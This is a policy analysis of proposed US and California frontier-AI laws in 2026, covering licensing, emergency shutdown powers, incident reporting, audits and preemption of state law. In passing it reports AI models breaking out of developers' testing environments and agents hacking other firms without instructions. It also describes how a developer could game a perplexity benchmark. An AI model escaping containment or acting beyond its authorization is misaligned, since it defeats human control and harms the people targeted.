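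A developer could game the perplexity figure by blending each of the model's predictions half and half with a random guess among 100,000 words. This would nearly halve the probability of each correct word and raise a perplexity of 4 to almost 8. The model's first choice of word would stay the same, so a product that always used the first choice would behave as before. Inspectors with access to the original model could detect this, but an agreement based on published figures would not give them that access.

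Perplexity also has no useful human reference point. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small models predicted text better than people did, years before models could do most office work. A perplexity score alone therefore cannot show how far a model exceeds people at anything that matters. These objections apply only to perplexity as the measure, and agreed limits could use a different one if researchers found a better option.

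The SAFE AI Act would leave the choice of measure to CAISI. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. Inputs are easier to count than capabilities. If the computation used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI assumes, it will be about 97 times as large in three years. A rule that let it no more than double each year would limit the increase to eightfold, and officials could check compliance against a developer's chips. Better algorithms would still raise capabilities, so the rule would slow progress by an uncertain amount.

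CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. California's official recommendations of 18 November similarly call for powers to cap recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) and to order an immediate shutdown. Bureau of AI reports that the governor-elect intends to work with legislators on the recommendations from January.

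Lorica doubts that anyone can enforce such a cap without a clearer definition of self-improvement. Engineers already use coding agents to improve training software, and an agent may run experiments and select the best results, but which of these counts is unclear. Lorica thinks it would be more practical to make laboratories evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor, though he doubts that a laboratory's own assessment would be enough. A legislature could also regulate the decision instead of the technique, for example by requiring a named person to approve each large training run. Compliance would be easy to check, but a manager could meet the requirement by approving everything an AI suggests.

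### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026).

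The case for a ban is simplest for those who believe that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. On that view, a licensing office would have no applications it could safely approve, and an emergency order might come after the system had learned to evade it. It is hard to decide when a ban should apply. A developer may discover too late that it has broken a ban covering only superintelligence itself. A ban that also covers precursors can apply in time, but the early signs of superintelligence include skills that customers pay for, such as programming and research. This is the complaint in the Reason article's title. A ban limited to automated AI research would affect fewer products, though it would need the definition that Lorica finds missing.

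### Incumbents and foreign competitors

Licensing favors companies that can afford to apply. If an application cost $20 million, it would take 0.25 percent of the yearly AI budget of a laboratory spending $8 billion, but 5 percent of the budget of a challenger spending $400 million. Some people were suspicious of OpenAI's early support for licensing for this reason. Government could charge smaller applicants less, but they would still lose months waiting. Emergency powers favor large companies much less, because they cost a company little until an official issues an order. A capability limit hurts the leaders more than their rivals, because the leaders have to stop while the rivals catch up.

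How easily a developer could avoid these rules by moving abroad depends on what they control. A licence to release a model can apply to anyone who serves American customers, so a company that moved its headquarters would still need one unless it gave up the American market. A licence to train, or a cap on computing, is easier to avoid because a developer could train the model in another country. None of these rules would stop a foreign developer from publishing its model's weights, and an emergency order cannot recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. Lorica regards short delays for safety tests as a reasonable compromise but worries about how coordinated slowdowns would affect competition. A delay of a few weeks would reduce a country's lead only slightly, but a long pause or a ban would need at least China's agreement and some way to verify it.

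### What legislators could adopt soon

Congress could pass an emergency power now, because officials would need evidence of a specific danger rather than a general test of safety. Congress should also require developers to keep their shutdown systems working. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, developers would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. Bureau of AI recommends drills that record how long a shutdown takes and which other services fail. Officials should know whether a hospital relies on the model before they order a shutdown.

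A short waiting period is almost as easy to adopt. The rule could require a developer to notify CAISI 30 days before releasing a frontier model or using it widely inside the company. The developer could then proceed unless an official issued an emergency order. The June order already provides for a similar period by agreement. Testers sometimes find a serious danger in less than 30 days, although that is not enough time to prove that a model is safe.

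Full licensing should wait until examiners can agree in their assessments of models. Legislators could write this condition into the statute by delaying licensing until two independent teams, testing the same models with the same access, usually reach the same verdict. Limits on computing power could start earlier, since officials can already count chips. Limits on what models can do would need a measure that stays reliable when developers stand to gain or lose billions of dollars from the result.

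## What bills and company proposals put first

Sponsors rarely rank a bill's provisions in public, but they do decide which duties start at once, which wait for an agency to write rules, and which they will give up for votes. These decisions are some evidence of the sponsors' priorities, but a duty may also come early only because nobody powerful objected to it. The FRONTIER Act is the most useful bill to study because its sponsors have rewritten it in public.

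### How the Great American AI Act became the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft followed a shift in the Trump administration, which *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Before then, officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws. The draft also came within weeks of the Illinois legislature passing its frontier bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

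Rules for frontier models took up only part of the first of the draft's four titles. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also lists AI lessons in schools, heavier penalties for fraud committed with AI, and a study of liquid cooling for data centers. The draft would have required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. A package this broad gives many members of Congress a reason to vote for it and many groups something to oppose. Ten days after the draft's release, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labor.

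Seven weeks after publishing the draft, the sponsors introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, that dealt only with frontier models.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Federal body in charge | CAISI | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must hire an IVO | All large developers | Very large developers only |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
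| Emergency orders | None | Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Nothing |
| State laws | Overrides laws aimed at AI development, for three years | Overrides laws on three subjects, with no expiry date |

The sponsors seem to have borrowed some of the additions from the state laws they wanted to displace. The 72-hour deadline matches the one in Illinois's new law. The compliance audit is also very close to Illinois's, including the right to restrict an auditor's note-taking.

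*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons for the bill. Obernolte wanted to protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and argued that such incidents should not be kept secret. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect and only a first step, but wanted one that "can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law".

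None of them explained why the July bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protection. The draft would have entitled workers who suffered retaliation to reinstatement, double their lost pay, damages and legal costs. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, called this the draft's best-designed provision because it covered the whole industry and workers could not sign the rights away. The advocacy group ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

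Opposition from Obernolte is unlikely to be why the FRONTIER Act omits whistleblower protections, since he had helped introduce a separate AI whistleblower bill in 2025. Committee procedure may be a better explanation. The House sends a bill to every committee whose subject it touches, and employment rules would normally bring in the Committee on Education and the Workforce. Without them, the act went only to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. If this was the reason, the sponsors wanted a faster route, and the omission is only weak evidence that they thought whistleblowers unimportant.

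### A new office and corrective action

The July bill also moved the work from CAISI to a new Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong analysis, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, apparently without a Senate vote, which would fill the post sooner but leave its holder more dependent on the administration. The June draft authorized money for CAISI, but the July summary mentions no sum for the new office. The office would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, IVOs, and the changes to a model or framework that trigger new duties.

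CAISI could still survive. On 25 June the House Science committee approved a separate Obernolte bill that would give it a permanent basis in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. If both bills passed, CAISI could test models while another part of the Commerce Department wrote and enforced the rules. This might protect CAISI's relationship with developers, who may cooperate more readily with a tester that cannot fine them. The two offices would also compete for the same few specialists.

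For problems short of an emergency, the July text relies on corrective action. An IVO that finds a developer's precautions inadequate must recommend changes in a report sent to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The Under Secretary's rules would specify when corrective action is mandatory. The IVO has a reason to be candid, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

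Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the July bill the most promising proposal so far because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. That is an advantage when methods change every few months. But the bill leaves the hardest decision, how much safety is enough, to organizations and rules that do not yet exist.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision adds near misses to the reporting duty, which closes one of the gaps that the 2026 incidents exposed.

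### What would start when

The start dates in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives set an order of priority. If the text became law on 1 July 2027, developers would have to provide a transparency report on each new frontier model from that day, because the text sets no later date for this duty. The Under Secretary would have until 28 December 2027 to finish the rules and open a channel for incident reports. Large developers would have until 1 July 2028 to publish a safety framework, register, and hire a compliance auditor.

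IVO assessments would come last, because the deadline for hiring an IVO depends on when the first one with room for a client gets its licence. If it got its licence on 1 October 2028, a very large developer would have until 1 October 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first assessment might not arrive until April 2030. By then, at the growth rate Epoch AI assumes, the largest training run would be about 66 times as large as on the day the bill became law.

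This is roughly the order that Toner and Fist recommended in 2023, with information first and safety judgments later. Emergency orders are the exception. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists no separate start date for them, so the Secretary might be able to halt a model long before anyone has assessed the developer's precautions.

The registration duty is stricter in form than in practice. Like a licence, it would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current statement of its identity and owners. But the Under Secretary would have no safety test to apply before accepting the statement. The fine for going without one would be $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking the transparency rules, which adds up to $3.65 million over a year.

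Other proposals put different duties first.

| Proposal | First | Later | Left out | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Transparency reports, then incident reports within about six months | Frameworks, registration and compliance audits after a year, then IVO assessments | Whistleblower protection | In committee, with a revision under way |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency halting orders | Most other duties, after 18 months | Any ban on stronger state laws | An outline |
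| ARI blueprint | Government examiners | Approved private verifiers, if a market develops | Broad preemption | A proposal to Congress |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Evaluations, comparable reports and audits, in no stated order | None stated | Power for CAISI to block a release | A proposal to Congress |
| California | Disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection, in force since January | Shutdown orders and caps on recursive self-improvement | Mandatory audits, which SB 53 lacks | Recommendations published on 18 November |

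Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the SAFE AI Act outline on the same day as Trahan's revision. Jacobs argued that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other firms. Anyone who believes this has good reason to give officials an emergency brake first. Maloy, a Utah Republican, put more weight on clear rules, an outside check and room for states to act. Their reasons, which Jacobs's office published, differ enough that the outline is probably a compromise too. Beyer was still asking experts and committees for advice on the text.

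ARI puts government examiners first because no private market for independent checking exists yet, and it wants officials to keep the power to step in if private firms later fail. The FRONTIER Act instead relies on licences and guaranteed customers to create IVOs, and the duty to hire one never begins if none form.

### What the companies offer

ARI (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all published proposals for federal law. A company that expects regulation has an interest in shaping it, so these documents are better evidence of what developers will accept than of what would reduce risk most.

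The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint because many of the obligations it lists cannot work until new methods are developed. These obligations include severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a condition on government purchases. If Congress barred federal agencies from buying models that had not passed an evaluation, and no agreed evaluation were ready, the agencies could either buy nothing or accept whatever test the seller offered. They would be much more likely to accept the seller's test, and the rule would then reward sellers for choosing easy tests.

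A better version would set a date for publishing the tests and start the purchasing condition some months later. Congress would also need to fund the research first, even though a ban on unsafe purchases is more appealing to announce.

Anthropic's October draft combined a low compute threshold with a narrow power to stop a model. It would have covered some developers that the FRONTIER Act misses, but given officials less control over the leading developers. This combination suits a leading company, because smaller rivals would share the paperwork and nobody could quickly stop the company's next release. Anthropic may also distrust officials with the power to halt its work, as many people would.

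OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft both provide for oversight, but neither gives the agency that knows most about a model the power to stop it. The July FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI endorsed, does give the Commerce Department that power. OpenAI's endorsement suggests that its blueprint was an opening offer, and that developers will accept more oversight than they propose when a bill also gives them something they want, which for most of them is a single national standard.

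### The price of a national standard

Federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, as the national minimum wage does, or it can preempt state law by setting one rule that states can't add to. In 2025 the House voted to ban enforcement of many state AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules in return. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

Obernolte and Trahan offered a fairer exchange, in which federal duties would replace state ones. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the FRONTIER Act, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Only three states have frontier laws so far, and their duties largely overlap, so the patchwork is more a prediction than a present burden. The prediction may still be right, since California's new recommendations go well beyond anything in New York or Illinois.

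Bullock and Winter had argued for building up government capacity before regulating heavily. Bullock thought the June draft contained the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but he judged the draft harmful overall because it overrode too much state law. It would have displaced any state law aimed specifically at developing AI models, while leaving alone general laws, common-law claims and rules on how people use AI. The states would have regained their powers after three years.

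The July bill is narrower but permanent. It stops states from imposing new obligations on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. SB 53's whistleblower section would probably survive because it covers none of these subjects.

California's latest recommendations might survive as well. An order to shut down a model is not a transparency, auditing or reporting rule, and the July bill's limits on emergency action bind only federal officials. The June draft would almost certainly have blocked such a state power for three years. A developer that supports the July bill to escape state regulation could therefore find that California can still shut down its model, even though the state can no longer ask for its safety framework. Companies would certainly ask the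 courts to settle where the boundary lies.

Dropping the three-year sunset is a serious drawback, because the sunset would have given Congress a deadline to improve its rule or return the subject to the states. Without it, an outdated federal standard could stay in place for decades, as the weak tobacco warning did while blocking tougher state action. The sponsors could restore the limit and keep the narrower scope. Developers would object that three years is too short to plan around, and five might be a reasonable compromise.

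*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also warns that the July bill doesn't make its override of state law depend on the federal duties staying in force. Technology companies have a record of challenging disclosure laws as compelled speech. In August 2024, after the industry group NetChoice sued, a federal appeals court kept on hold the part of a California children's safety law that required companies to write reports on how their products might harm children. If a court struck down the FRONTIER Act's transparency duties on similar grounds, states might still be unable to replace them.

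Restoring SB 53 would only partly solve this problem, because its public reports would be open to the same challenge. Preemption would mainly deprive states of the chance to try something different, such as requiring confidential reports to an inspector. One extra sentence could protect that chance by ending preemption on any subject where the federal duty is struck down.

California's framework duty already applies, but the federal one would not begin until a year after the bill became law. If preemption took effect immediately, developers could spend up to a year with no enforceable duty to follow a published framework, even if no court intervened. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

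Whether preemption is worth accepting depends on how much it improves a bill's chance of passing and on what states would do if their laws weren't preempted. Suppose, with invented figures, that state laws now prevent 3 units of harm a year. A federal law that replaced them would prevent 5 and has a 40 percent chance of passing. A federal minimum on top of the state laws would bring the total to 6 but has only a 15 percent chance. The expected harm prevented is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3, or 3.8 units a year, with the first bill and 0.15 × 6 + 0.85 × 3, or 3.45, with the second, so preemption is worth accepting on these figures.

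Now suppose the states would otherwise strengthen their laws until those laws prevented 5 units. Replacing them would gain nothing, so the first option is worth 5. The federal minimum would bring the total to 8 and have an expected value of 5.45. So people who expect California to keep legislating should be much less willing to trade away its powers than people who think state progress has stalled.

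The SAFE AI Act's sponsors chose a federal minimum, which Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling". ARI would accept narrow preemption if Congress met certain conditions. Neither position rules out an early federal law. But supporters of a bill that gives companies no relief from state rules lose one of their best arguments with Republicans and the White House, and have to find votes elsewhere.

### Starting with existing law

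Some legislators doubt that Congress needs a frontier bill. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members at a House Oversight subcommittee hearing on 2 December suggested current law might already provide suitable ways to deal with AI-driven cyberattacks. Under this approach, Congress would first check what prosecutors and sector regulators can already do, then legislate only for what they cannot.

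The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, works well against criminals because it covers people who intentionally get into a computer without authorization, whatever software they use. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because prosecutors would have to find a person who intended the intrusion, and the agents seem to have acted without instructions. California is suing OpenAI under consumer law, which may fill part of the gap, but only after the damage is done and only if a judge accepts the state's theory.

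No sector regulator supervises a laboratory where a model is still in training, and most of the duties in these bills concern what happens before any sector regulator is involved. An inventory of existing powers would still be useful, and officials could complete it in a few months.

### Britain's preference for international principles

UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham would put an international agreement on AI before domestic legislation. In a statement on 30 November, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In September, a parliamentary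 committee had called for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The companies on Sexton's list of frontier developers are American, French and Chinese, so a British statute could more easily control what they offer in Britain than how they train models elsewhere. Incidents also cross borders. California's law would not have required anyone to warn Australia about the breach of its Medicare portal, but an international compact might have.

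But Britain could do more at home without waiting for the G20. A government that promises to share news of incidents needs a way to learn about them, and the AI Security Institute tests models only by agreement with developers, who can refuse. A short British law requiring incident reports would give the government information to share under the compact and show other countries how burdensome such a rule is. Burnham's sequence makes more sense for strict limits on development, which a company could avoid by working abroad, than for a duty to report.

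### Prospects in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. In August Subramanyam pressed for a September markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted to add language on containing models because of the Hugging Face attack, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. On 16 September Trahan and Beyer led members of both parties in pressing for faster action, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

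Neither Obernolte nor Trahan holds a leadership position on the Energy and Commerce Committee, as IAPP's *A view from DC* noted in June. They can write a bill and recruit supporters, but the chair decides when the committee considers it, regardless of the draft's technical quality.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed by then expires, including the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and the Sanders ban. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but they lose their place in committee and have to collect cosponsors again. This would set the SAFE AI Act's sponsors back less, since they have published only an outline so far. The most realistic way for members to pass a frontier law this year is to attach it to a bill that Congress already has to pass.

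After their victory in November's midterm elections, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings in any chamber they control. Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI Act outline appeared 16 days after the election, when their sponsors knew they would be bargaining under new leadership. Whistleblower protection and a federal minimum should now be more likely to pass, while preemption will be harder to pass on its own.

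President Trump can still veto anything the new Congress passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. A Democratic bill that leaves every state law in place would need Republican votes and Trump's signature, but his administration wants those laws displaced. Congress will probably revisit the exchange at the center of the FRONTIER Act in some form, although Democrats will be able to ask for more in return for preempting state laws than Trahan could in June.

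California has fewer obstacles, and its legislators can take up the 18 November recommendations in January. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so powers passed in 2027 would begin in 2028 unless two-thirds of both houses voted to start them at once. If Congress is still negotiating by then, it will have to decide whether to override a state that can already halt a dangerous model, which is harder than overriding one that only asks for reports.
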